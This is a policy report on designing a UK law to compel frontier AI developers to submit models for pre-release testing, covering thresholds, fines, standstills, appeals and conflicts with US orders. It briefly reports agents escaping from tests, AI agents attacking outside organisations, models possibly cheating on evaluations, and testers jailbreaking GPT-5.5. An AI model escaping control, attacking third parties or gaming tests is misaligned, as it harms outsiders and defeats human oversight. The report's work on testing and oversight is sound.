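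Most changes that matter to the Institute would use far less than that. A company can remove safeguards from an open-weight model with very little training, and a software change can give a model new tools with no training at all. The Institute saw sharp improvement between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Britain shouldn't use the one-third rule to decide when to test a model again.

California requires a new public report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but lets large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. An outside definition would be more reliable. UK law could require developers to notify the Institute if their own tests showed a marked improvement in a listed ability, if they weakened the safeguards, or if they gave the model much more freedom to act. They would not have to report small corrections.

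The rule on safeguards would have required Anthropic to notify the Institute about both Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stronger safeguards.

### British start-ups and universities

Very few British start-ups or universities would train a model large enough to trigger notification. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. If one project used the whole machine and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would take about 53 days to reach the EU's threshold and nearly 18 months to reach California's. No ordinary academic project would get the whole machine for that long.

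A start-up is more likely to adapt somebody else's model. California's law doesn't cover someone who spends a few thousand pounds doing this, because it defines a developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The law includes the original training when it measures a model's compute, so without that definition, anyone who fine-tuned a very large model could count as a frontier developer. British drafters should define the term just as carefully.

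The Tony Blair Institute wants to exempt developers with few resources, at least at first. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research. But a complete exemption for universities would be risky, because a model designed for biology can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and several universities released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, which the formula converts to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data because they were worried about misuse.

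President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Britain could adopt a similar threshold, above which the developer would fill in a short form and the Institute would test the model for free. Specialised models aren't frontier models in the usual sense, so an Act would have to mention them explicitly.

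### What connection with Britain should be enough?

The narrowest option is to cover only models built in Britain. ControlAI's draft bill defines this fairly broadly. Work would count as British if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational steps happened in Britain, and a court could consider who approved the funding or had the power to cancel the project. The bill might cover a model that a London team directed using computers in the United States, but not one built entirely there.

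A market test would reach further. The EU's law applies to any developer that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based and whether it supplies the model as a download, through an app or through a cloud service. A British version would cover most of the important models, but it would miss those that a company offers only to American customers. It would have applied to the restricted Mythos 5.1 only because the public could use Fable 5.1. If Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 alone, there would have been no supply in Britain to trigger the duty.

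The duty could instead depend on the developer's connection to Britain. A company that sells any AI model in Britain, or has a substantial AI research team here, would have to notify the government of every frontier model it builds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all meet that description. This would cover internal models and limited releases, and a company couldn't avoid it by delaying the British launch of one product. It would also regulate more of what foreign companies do at home, so Parliament might reasonably require notification of every model but compel access only to those that the company plans to supply or use in Britain. Compulsory access would still not cover a model like Mythos 5.1 if the company released it only in America.

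The broadest rule would cover any model that could harm people in Britain. Almost any model with strong hacking abilities could, wherever its developer is based, so the rule would exclude very little. A foreign company with no British customers would also have little reason to comply.

### Who should set the numbers?

Parliament could write the thresholds, or even the names of the companies, into the Act. Developers would know whether they were covered, and a minister couldn't quietly exempt a favoured company. But a 2023 list of companies would probably have left out DeepSeek, and a compute threshold chosen then would now cover many ordinary models. California's definition has this problem. The state's Department of Technology must review it every year, considering whether developers can tell in advance if it covers them and whether outsiders can check, but the department can only recommend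 changes to the legislature.

Regulations are quicker to change, but a power to change them may go unused. The European Commission must adjust the EU's compute threshold when technology makes this necessary. Yet Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so, though experts and EU governments had asked it to. Companies could also fairly complain if the rules changed halfway through a training run costing hundreds of millions of pounds.

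The Tony Blair Institute recommends leaving technical thresholds out of the Act, and ControlAI's bill does this in part. The bill lists the dangerous skills that ministers must specify and lets them add others only if both Houses approve. But ministers could add to the list of controlled resources, such as computing power, through regulations that take effect unless Parliament objects. The lighter scrutiny for resources is odd, since a change to a compute figure could bring dozens of companies under the law.

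The Act should name the risks and the kinds of trigger, and leave the threshold figures to regulations that both Houses must approve. Ministers should have to review the figures at least once a year and publish the Institute's advice beforehand, including when they want to raise a threshold and exempt some companies. New figures could apply only to training runs that haven't started. A temporary power to designate a developer would cover an unexpectedly capable model in the meantime, and it could lapse after six months unless Parliament extended it.

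## How could access be compelled and the duty enforced?

British regulators and ministers already have most of the powers that a testing duty would need. Ofcom can make a company run a test and can watch the results come in, financial regulators can make a bank pay for an outside investigation of itself, and ministers can block the sale of sensitive technology. Parliament could easily copy these provisions, but it wrote most of them for companies that will still be running the same service a year later. The Institute might have a month to test a model before its launch. A testing law would therefore also need a standstill, a rule that a developer can't release a covered model until the Institute has had a working version for a fixed time.

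### Notifications and questions

The mildest power would be to make developers tell the government that a model is coming. A 2024 amendment to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs state surveillance, created a similar power. The Home Secretary can order a telecoms or internet company to give warning before it changes its service in ways that could affect the authorities' access to data, though the order doesn't stop the change. Outsiders can't tell how often the Home Secretary uses this power, because a company that receives an order isn't normally allowed to say so.

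Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying a large enough stake in a British company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government first, and a deal completed without approval is void. The government received more than 1,000 notifications in 2024–25, far more than frontier developers would send under a similar rule for AI models.

A demand for information goes further. The closest precedent is the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety work. Ofcom must explain why it wants the information, and the demand must be proportionate. Ofcom can also make a company "obtain or generate" information, so the company can't refuse on the grounds that it never measured something. A similar clause would prevent an AI developer from avoiding disclosure by choosing not to test how good its model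 is at hacking.

Ofcom has fined companies for giving it inaccurate information. It fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 over data about its parental controls, and the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million in March 2025 over answers about age checks. Both cases fell under older rules for video-sharing platforms.

### Access to the model

No British regulator has a power designed for testing an unreleased AI model, but Ofcom's existing powers come fairly close. Ofcom can require an online service, with at least seven days' notice, to let Ofcom staff watch remotely and in real time while an algorithm operates or the company performs a test. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* treats a demand to perform a test as separate from a demand for remote viewing.

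Watching a company's engineers use a model would not be enough for the Institute. Its testers spent six hours finding the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and they couldn't have done that by watching an OpenAI engineer. Ofcom also can't use its power outside online safety, for example to find out whether a model could attack a power station.

The Investigatory Powers Act is more forceful. Its technical capability notices can make a company build or keep the means to give data to the authorities. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the Home Office had served one on Apple over encrypted cloud backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users that February and said it would never build a back door. A testing power would require much less, since the Institute needs temporary use of a model and no customer's private data. But ministers would be wise to avoid the secrecy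 surrounding the Apple notice, which made it harder for them to explain what they wanted.

### Expert reports and inspections

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, regulators can order a report on a bank from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy or law firm, and the bank pays for it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does this dozens of times in a typical year. The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom the same power and requires a company's current and former workers to help the skilled person.

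These reports can take years. In January 2014 the FCA announced a skilled person's review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, and it received the final report in September 2016. A review like that would be too slow to use before a launch, but it would suit an audit of a developer's internal monitoring or an investigation into how an agent escaped from a test.

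Inspection is the next step up. Ofcom can enter a company's premises, with or without a warrant depending on the circumstances, or audit the company. The Online Safety Act requires at least 28 days' notice of an audit and lets Ofcom interview only staff who are willing. But in a formal investigation, Ofcom can compel employees to answer questions.

Data protection law shows why notice matters. On 19 March 2018 the Information Commissioner announced that she would seek a warrant to search the London office of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data. Her staff entered it four days later. Later that year Parliament gave her the power to demand access at much shorter notice.

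Surprise inspections of AI companies are better for catching dishonesty than for testing models. Inspectors could find launch plans, internal test results and messages showing that the company had misled the Institute, but they probably wouldn't find a model they could test, because the weights might be in a data centre thousands of miles away.

### What a fine would cost

The table shows the most that a developer with annual revenue of $68 billion could pay for a single breach lasting 30 days. That revenue is four times Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The table includes two American proposals, the bill described in Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* and a Senate bill reported by Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

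| Law or proposal | Cap | Most this developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| UK financial services law | None | No limit |
| Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | $6.8 billion |
| National Security and Investment Act | £10 million or 5% of worldwide turnover | $3.4 billion |
| UK data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | $2.72 billion |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $2.04 billion |
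| Lieu bill | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | $60 million, or $600 million |
| Senate bill | $250,000 per violation, per day | $7.5 million |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million |
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million |

Where a law gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher one applies. The Online Safety Act figure is based on all the developer's revenue, but Ofcom counts only revenue connected with the services it regulates.

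California's cap of $1 million per violation is trivial for a developer of this size, which would earn that much in less than eight minutes. A prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, but would need 2,040 to match the EU's maximum fine.

A company deciding whether to wait for the testers would compare the likely fine with the cost of delay. If a three-week delay cost this developer a tenth of its revenue for those weeks, it would lose about $390 million. The European cap is more than five times that, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. In July 2019 the Information Commissioner said she intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach, but the fine imposed 15 months later was £20 million. If a regulator proposed $2.04 billion and then cut it by the same proportion, this developer would pay about $220 million, so breaking the law would cost it less than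 waiting.

The cap would also be too low for a fast-growing developer, because these percentages normally apply to revenue from the last full financial year. If the developer's revenue had grown tenfold since then, the cap would be a tenth of what it would be on current revenue. A British law could use the most recent four quarters instead. It could also add daily fines. ControlAI's draft bill would allow up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day an offence continued, which is about $9.3 million a day for this developer.

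### Managers who can be fined or jailed

Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager who can ensure that it answers an information notice properly. If the company ignores the notice and the manager hasn't taken all reasonable steps to prevent this, a court can fine the manager. If the company knowingly gives false answers or destroys evidence, and the manager hasn't taken all reasonable steps to prevent this, the manager can go to prison for up to two years.

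Financial regulators have penalised technology managers personally. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system and locked many customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure the bank had properly checked whether its main supplier was ready.

A testing law could require one executive at the developer to sign a statement that the version sent to the Institute matches the one customers will get. This would take little effort and would help deter the developer from submitting one model and releasing another. The law should limit criminal liability to false signed statements and deliberate concealment.

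ControlAI's draft goes much further. It would treat anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for a company's offence as having committed it, with a defence based on what the person intended and could have known. This liability could easily frighten the engineers whose frank advice the Institute needs. The draft would also make a convicted developer forfeit its model weights, which the court would normally have to order destroyed.

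### Restricting a service or stopping a release

If a company ignores its fines under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to cut it off from businesses it depends on. A service restriction order can make payment companies, search engines and advertising networks stop dealing with a service, and a related order can make broadband companies and app stores block it. The court must find the order appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. Ofcom can seek an interim order before proving a breach if one is likely and the possible harm is too serious to wait.

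Ofcom's early cases under the Act mostly ended in fines, new age checks or websites choosing to block British visitors. Courts have long experience with blocking orders, though, because the High Court has been ordering broadband companies to block pirate websites since 2011.

An order of this kind could stop a developer from selling a new model to British customers. But it would do nothing about a model that the developer used only internally, and very little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied.

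The strongest power is to block a release. In July 2022 the business secretary used the National Security and Investment Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The case is a useful precedent because ministers acted before the technology was transferred.

The FCA can restrict a financial product for up to 12 months without its usual consultation. It did this in January 2020 to stop firms marketing speculative mini-bonds to ordinary investors, and made the ban permanent a year later. But London Capital & Finance, which had sold mini-bonds to more than 11,000 people, had collapsed a year before the temporary ban.

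The Information Commissioner has already used data protection law to get a company to improve its risk assessment for an AI chatbot. Snap gave all its British users a chatbot called My AI in April 2023. That October the Commissioner issued a preliminary notice saying that Snap might have to withdraw it, because the company appeared not to have assessed the privacy risks properly. Snap improved its assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout those 13 months.

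Lord Clement-Jones's proposed emergency power could also shut down data centres, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A stop order is useful only if the company can obey it, so the Lieu bill would require developers to maintain the technical means to stop a model and suspend users' accounts. Britain could sensibly adopt that requirement even if nobody ever issued an order.

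### What the European Commission can do

The EU has the closest equivalent to the power British campaigners want. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. It can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, or when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, so it doesn't have to prove a breach first. The Commission's AI Office can hold an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for access.

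The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's API, source code and weights, and to the computers hosting it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for proper testing. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would protect the test questions. While these rules were in draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argued that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous and harder to trust.

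The rules are weaker before a model is released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the regulation lets it keep a model off the market in an emergency if it finds, on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. But this power is exceptional, and the EU has no routine test before each launch. A developer might also argue in court that the Commission can't use a procedural regulation to give itself the power to impose an emergency ban.

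EU enforcement has so far consisted mainly of requests for information. The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mills gives the date as 1 September and says the requests went to more than 30 companies. They covered safety, security and copyright, and developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions.

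The Commission then became more threatening. On 11 September its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October it disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) says that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

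Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. British drafters could avoid that argument by stating that their duty covers models still in development. As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had neither fined a developer of a general-purpose model nor formally demanded access to one. The Act is therefore an example of how to write the power, but there is little evidence yet of how developers respond when a regulator uses it.

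### Protecting secrets

A frontier model may be the most valuable thing a company owns, so the Institute should normally test on the developer's own computers, without taking a copy of the weights. If it needed a copy, the law could require a judge's approval. Similarly, under the Investigatory Powers Act, a senior judge must approve a technical capability notice before ministers can issue it. The company can then ask for a review, in which a board of industry and government members considers the technical demands and their cost.

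Staff and contractors should face prosecution if they leak what they see. Under financial services law, disclosing a firm's confidential information without authorisation can lead to two years in prison. The EU checks an outside expert's commercial ties over at least the previous 12 months.

Britain would also need rules for people moving in the other direction, since a tester who has just examined one company's unreleased model could take a job with its main competitor. In EU cases, outside lawyers and experts who see a company's confidential file must tell the Commission if they join one of that company's competitors within three years. A short ban on working for competitors would protect developers better, but it could make it harder for the Institute to recruit.

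Parliament should also restrict what foreign governments can see. The Online Safety Act's rules would be a reasonable starting point. Under the Act, Ofcom can share information only with overseas regulators that ministers have listed in regulations, and those regulators can't use it for another purpose or pass it on without Ofcom's consent or a court order.

### Deadlines and appeals

A developer also needs to know when testing will end. The National Security and Investment Act gives ministers 30 working days to decide whether a deal needs a full investigation. The Institute's automated and specialist tests take two to four weeks, so a standstill of 20 working days would be realistic.

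The testing period should start only when the developer has supplied a working model and the agreed documents, and should pause if the model turns out to be misconfigured. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by delaying. If the Institute hadn't finished by the deadline, the developer could launch the model unless a court had approved a short extension. This would force ministers to give the Institute enough staff.

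Appeals could easily defeat the scheme. In data protection law, a company that appeals against a demand for information normally doesn't have to supply it until the appeal is over, unless the Commissioner has declared the matter urgent. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could appeal and then launch its model before the appeal was decided. But financial regulators can make some orders effective immediately. The FCA did this in June 2020, when the German payments company Wirecard collapsed, by stopping its British arm from doing regulated business. It lifted the restrictions within days.

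Testing should go ahead while an appeal continues. If the developer wins, the Institute can delete the results, and the company has lost some time. If the developer releases the model first and then loses, nobody can undo the release. Publication of the results can't be undone either, so it should wait until the appeal is over unless there is an immediate danger to the public.

The law should also limit how officials use what they learn. Under the Online Safety Act, prosecutors generally can't use compelled answers against the person who gave them, except in cases about false statements or where the person later says something inconsistent. A testing law could similarly stop regulators from fining a developer for a fault it had honestly disclosed. But it would still have to let ministers use the information to protect the public, because otherwise a company could make a dangerous model immune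 from action by disclosing its faults.

### Is access worth much without a power to block?

Suppose the Institute finds that anyone can get past a model's safeguards in an hour and get serious help with making a virus. The developer thinks the Institute is exaggerating and launches the model anyway.

With access, the Institute could still warn ministers and publish its disagreement with the company, leaving out the dangerous details. Customers might hesitate, and the written warning could count against the developer in any later lawsuit. Most companies would probably prefer to fix the problem, as OpenAI did with the weaknesses in GPT-5. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also strengthen the safeguards after launch.

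None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Delaying an open-weight release is therefore much easier to justify than delaying a product the company can withdraw the next day, and the law should treat the two differently.

Compelled access with a standstill would probably bring most of the benefit, because it would give the Institute time to find problems and the developer time to fix them. It also wouldn't require anyone to decide that a model is too dangerous, because a developer that refused to share its model would have to wait on the grounds that it hadn't done what the law requires.

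A power to block a launch would matter in the rare case where tests show a grave danger and the developer won't act. The power should be narrow, because developers might be less candid with the Institute if its findings could stop one. A minister could hold the power but would need a judge's approval within a day or two.

### What evidence should justify a block?

The evidence should show that the model gives substantial help with one of a few extreme harms named in the Act, such as a biological weapon or an attack on essential services. Ministers shouldn't be able to block a model just because its developer hasn't proved it safe, since no developer can prove that and ministers could then block any model.

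A single striking score shouldn't be enough to block a model. If a model completes a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to about 21% to 40%. The Institute should repeat any test whose result might lead to a block, and staff should read the records to check that the model didn't cheat. The developer should get the evidence and a chance to reply, even if it has only two days.

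Officials should also compare the model, including its safeguards, with what is already available. If anyone can download another model that gives the same help, blocking the new one would protect very few people. For a model on the company's own servers, the Institute would have to show that an attacker could realistically get past the safeguards, while for an open-weight model it should assume that somebody will remove them.

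Parliament could borrow the standard of proof for interim orders under the Online Safety Act, which require only a likely breach when the possible harm is very serious. A minister might then block a model that would probably help someone cause mass deaths, but would need much stronger evidence to delay one that made ordinary fraud slightly easier. Ministers should also have to consider whether a milder measure would work, such as switching off one feature or limiting the first release to vetted customers.

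A block could last 14 days, and any extension would need a judge's permission. The block should end as soon as the developer shows it has fixed the problem, and the Institute should have to check the fix within a few days. A 14-day delay would probably have given the Institute time to confirm whether OpenAI's repaired safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked.

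## Can UK law reach American developers, and would it duplicate American testing?

Parliament can pass a law that covers American AI developers, and Britain could probably enforce it against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have British offices and paying customers. But no British law could make them defy a binding order from their own government. A testing duty would therefore be much more useful when a developer is rushing to release a model than when the US government has told it not to share. American tests overlap with British ones, mainly on hacking, but Britain can't safely rely on them while the American institute keeps its results private.

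### Making a law is the easy part

Parliament can legislate for anyone, anywhere. The traditional example is a ban on smoking in the streets of Paris, which British courts would treat as valid but French police would not enforce.

British judges assume that an Act doesn't apply abroad unless Parliament has made that clear. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office handed a demand for documents to an executive of KBR, an American engineering group, who had come to London for a meeting. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the office's power to demand documents didn't extend to those the American parent company held overseas. A testing Act would need to say plainly that it covers foreign companies and models stored on foreign computers.

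The Online Safety Act covers services provided from abroad. In the written answer to Parliament *Internet*, Narayan (2026) said that Ofcom can fine a service, or ask a court to restrict it, "regardless of where it is based".

Even when a law is clearly worded, courts can take years to settle whether it reaches an American company. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal decided that British data protection law did apply.

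### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom's experience shows that a regulator can have a legal power and still struggle to enforce it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), said that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines worth more than £7 million on 11 providers. By 6 October 2026, two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

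Of the nine that hadn't paid Ofcom's fines, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). One American suicide forum has blocked British visitors but won't pay unless an American court recognises the fine, as its lawyer, Preston Byrne, explained in *Ofcom Snatches Defeat From the Jaws of Victory on the SaSu Case* (2026).

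American courts look unlikely to recognise a British fine. 4chan, an American message board, sued Ofcom in Washington in 2025, a few weeks before Ofcom fined it. The judge dismissed the case but remarked that American courts generally won't enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't enforce foreign penalties at all. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), by 4chan's lawyer Preston Byrne, treats this as a victory, but it was only a side remark, and the judge didn't decide whether Ofcom had broken any law. Still, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, has accepted that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

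Some fines go unpaid, but by Preston Byrne's own count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. Some fined companies also change their behaviour. In September Ofcom (2026) announced a £730,000 fine, including £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, on a pornography provider that had by then introduced age checks.

The largest companies challenge Ofcom in the London courts instead of ignoring it. In February it demanded data from Meta, TikTok and X about users' exposure to harmful material, and all three challenged the demands. On 30 October the High Court refused them permission to proceed (City AM's *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands* (2026)). Meta is separately fighting the formula Ofcom uses to set fines (Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*).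 Ofcom's chairman told MPs that it had two lawyers in court against 50 from the three companies, but that Meta was "engaging with us" despite suing Ofcom three times (UK Parliament's *Oral evidence* (2026)).

Anthropic and OpenAI are much more like Meta than 4chan. They want British business customers and government contracts, so they would probably argue about a testing duty in court and then obey the ruling. But the argument over Ofcom's demands took eight months, so testing should continue during an appeal.

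### What gives Britain a hold

Griffiths says that recovering a fine is "relatively straightforward" when a company has assets in Britain. Ofcom gets a court judgment and sends in bailiffs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Seizing office equipment wouldn't raise $2 billion, but a court can also redirect money that British customers owe the company.

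A developer could avoid this by moving its British sales to a subsidiary in another country. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom hold companies in the same group jointly liable in some cases, and a testing law should do the same. Prosecuting staff would be a weaker threat, because a sales manager in London can't release a model that engineers in San Francisco control.

Public contracts would give ministers leverage over American developers without a new Act. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its GOV.UK website. A contract could require the developer to let the Institute test each new model before departments use it. A developer might accept that term more readily than a legal requirement. But if it refused, the government would lose the product and the Institute still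 wouldn't get access to the model.

Access to the British market is the UK's strongest hold over American developers, but it works better for online safety than for AI testing. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Act only requires platforms to protect people in the UK, so they can use special controls for British visitors. A harmful website that blocks British visitors has largely done what Parliament wanted, but if an AI developer blocks them, the Institute still hasn't tested the model, and a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a British hospital.

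Two small additions would make the law easier to enforce against American developers. Britain could require foreign developers to appoint a representative to accept its notices, much as the EU's AI Act makes foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative inside the EU. This would address 4chan's argument that Ofcom's emails had no legal effect because Ofcom had bypassed the treaty for serving documents in America (Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*). Parliament should also let courts restrict a service whose owner hasn't paid a fine. Ofcom can't currently get such an order for non-payment alone, and Griffiths has suggested changing this.

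### What American law requires

As of early December 2026, no Act of Congress requires developers to show the US government a model before release, but the government still sees many models early through agreements, requests and one very effective order.

The oldest arrangement is with CAISI, the Institute's counterpart in the US Commerce Department. In August 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies can end these agreements. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026).

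Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a second route. It asks developers to give the US government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But RUSI points out that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the government gets access before any other "trusted partner".

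The White House finished the testing framework under this order on 3 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as voluntary and focused on hacking. Officials had not disclosed the text, the measures or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

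US export controls do bind American developers. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. RUSI says the company cut off all its customers to avoid mistakes, and that the dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak was. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

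Since then, it has been unclear whether the US government is asking developers to cooperate or ordering them to. In July Constantin reported that, under a programme called Gold Eagle, the government had to approve the lists of partners who could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the programme told CNBC it was not.

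| American measure | What it does | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Give it early access for testing | No, developers can withdraw |
| June executive order and August framework | Seek government access up to 30 days before release | No |
| Export directive of 12 June | Barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models | Yes, until the government lifted it |
| Gold Eagle | Gives officials a say over who gets certain models | Officially no, though sources dispute this |
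| Incident reporting, announced on 9 October | Tells developers to report security incidents | Officials say they "must", but the legal basis is unclear |
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Would create a regulator, testing and a power to block models | Not yet law |

Trump's AI task force made the announcement about incidents, according to The Straits Times, which called it a possible shift by a president who had often dismissed binding safety rules.

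The bills would change much more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

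If one of these bills passed, American officials would find it harder to call a British testing duty outlandish. The new law might also give the US government firmer control over when foreign testers see a model.

### When Washington says no and London says yes

If the Commerce Department issued another order like June's, and a British Act required the developer to give the Institute the same model before launch, the developer would almost certainly obey the American order. Deliberately breaking American export law can lead to 20 years in prison, and a company can lose its right to export anything. A British fine would be painful, but the developer's executives and most of its computers are in the United States.

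A developer's lawyers might dispute the American order, because using software over the internet hasn't generally counted as exporting it and the Institute normally tests through an API. But a court case would take far longer than the few weeks before a launch, and Anthropic complied in June.

The developer also couldn't rely on the American order to escape its duties in Britain. English courts can order a company to hand over documents even where foreign law forbids it, although they consider how likely the company is to be prosecuted abroad. In 2019 the Court of Appeal upheld such an order against Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank.

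If the British duty applied only to models supplied in Britain, an American developer could obey both governments by keeping the model out of the country. If it applied to every model built by a company with British customers, the developer might have no lawful option.

An Act should therefore accept a binding foreign ban as an excuse only if the developer tells the Institute about the ban straight away, applies for an American licence to share the model, and holds back any British release until the Institute can test it. A mere request from a foreign government shouldn't count.

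Britain and America have clashed before over whose orders a company must follow. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment containing American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher's government used a 1980 Act designed to resist foreign trade controls to order John Brown Engineering, a Scottish turbine maker, to carry out its contract. The company obeyed, and Washington imposed sanctions on it, then lifted them that November after the allies reached a settlement. The British order was harder for John Brown to ignore because its factory was in Clydebank, whereas an American AI developer would find an American order harder to ignore.

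A dispute over electronic messages is an even closer precedent, because Britain's power to demand them became really useful only when America agreed to let companies comply. In 2014 Britain explicitly claimed the power to demand messages from foreign technology companies, but American law generally stopped American companies from handing over the contents directly. The two governments signed an agreement in 2019 that removed this obstacle for many criminal investigations. After it took effect in October 2022, British authorities made thousands of requests.

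British testers could also travel to the United States to test the model alongside CAISI's staff. That would address the concern about extra copies and logins abroad, but an order like June's would still block them because it also covered foreigners inside the country. CAISI could run British tests on the Institute's behalf, but the Institute would have to share its secret questions and trust CAISI to do the elicitation.

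A standing exemption would be better. Washington could agree in advance that any restriction on a model would still allow access for named, security-cleared British testers. There is a precedent, since American export rules already make exceptions for some goods going to allied governments.

### Would a law have produced Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. A standstill of 20 working days would have required the company to supply the model by 3 August. Even if the model had arrived on time, the standstill would have ended while the Institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests.

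It probably wouldn't have arrived on time. The White House was asking developers to let American officials test new models first, and Anthropic had lost all its customers for two models for more than two weeks that summer after a dispute with the US government, so developers would have seen a British fine as the smaller danger.

A British law would still have let Anthropic reply that it was legally required to share the model, because the White House had only made a request, as far as anyone has shown. American officials would then have had to let the company comply, negotiate with London or issue a formal order. Events in June showed that they could issue one quickly. But ordering a company to cut off an ally's testers is harder to defend than asking it to wait, and some officials might have backed down.

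The duty would also have put British ministers in a better position. They would have known about the model by early August, and Anthropic would have had to explain any refusal. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public (The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026)). He could have made a stronger case at that meeting by citing a breach of British law than by saying that Britain had hoped for cooperation.

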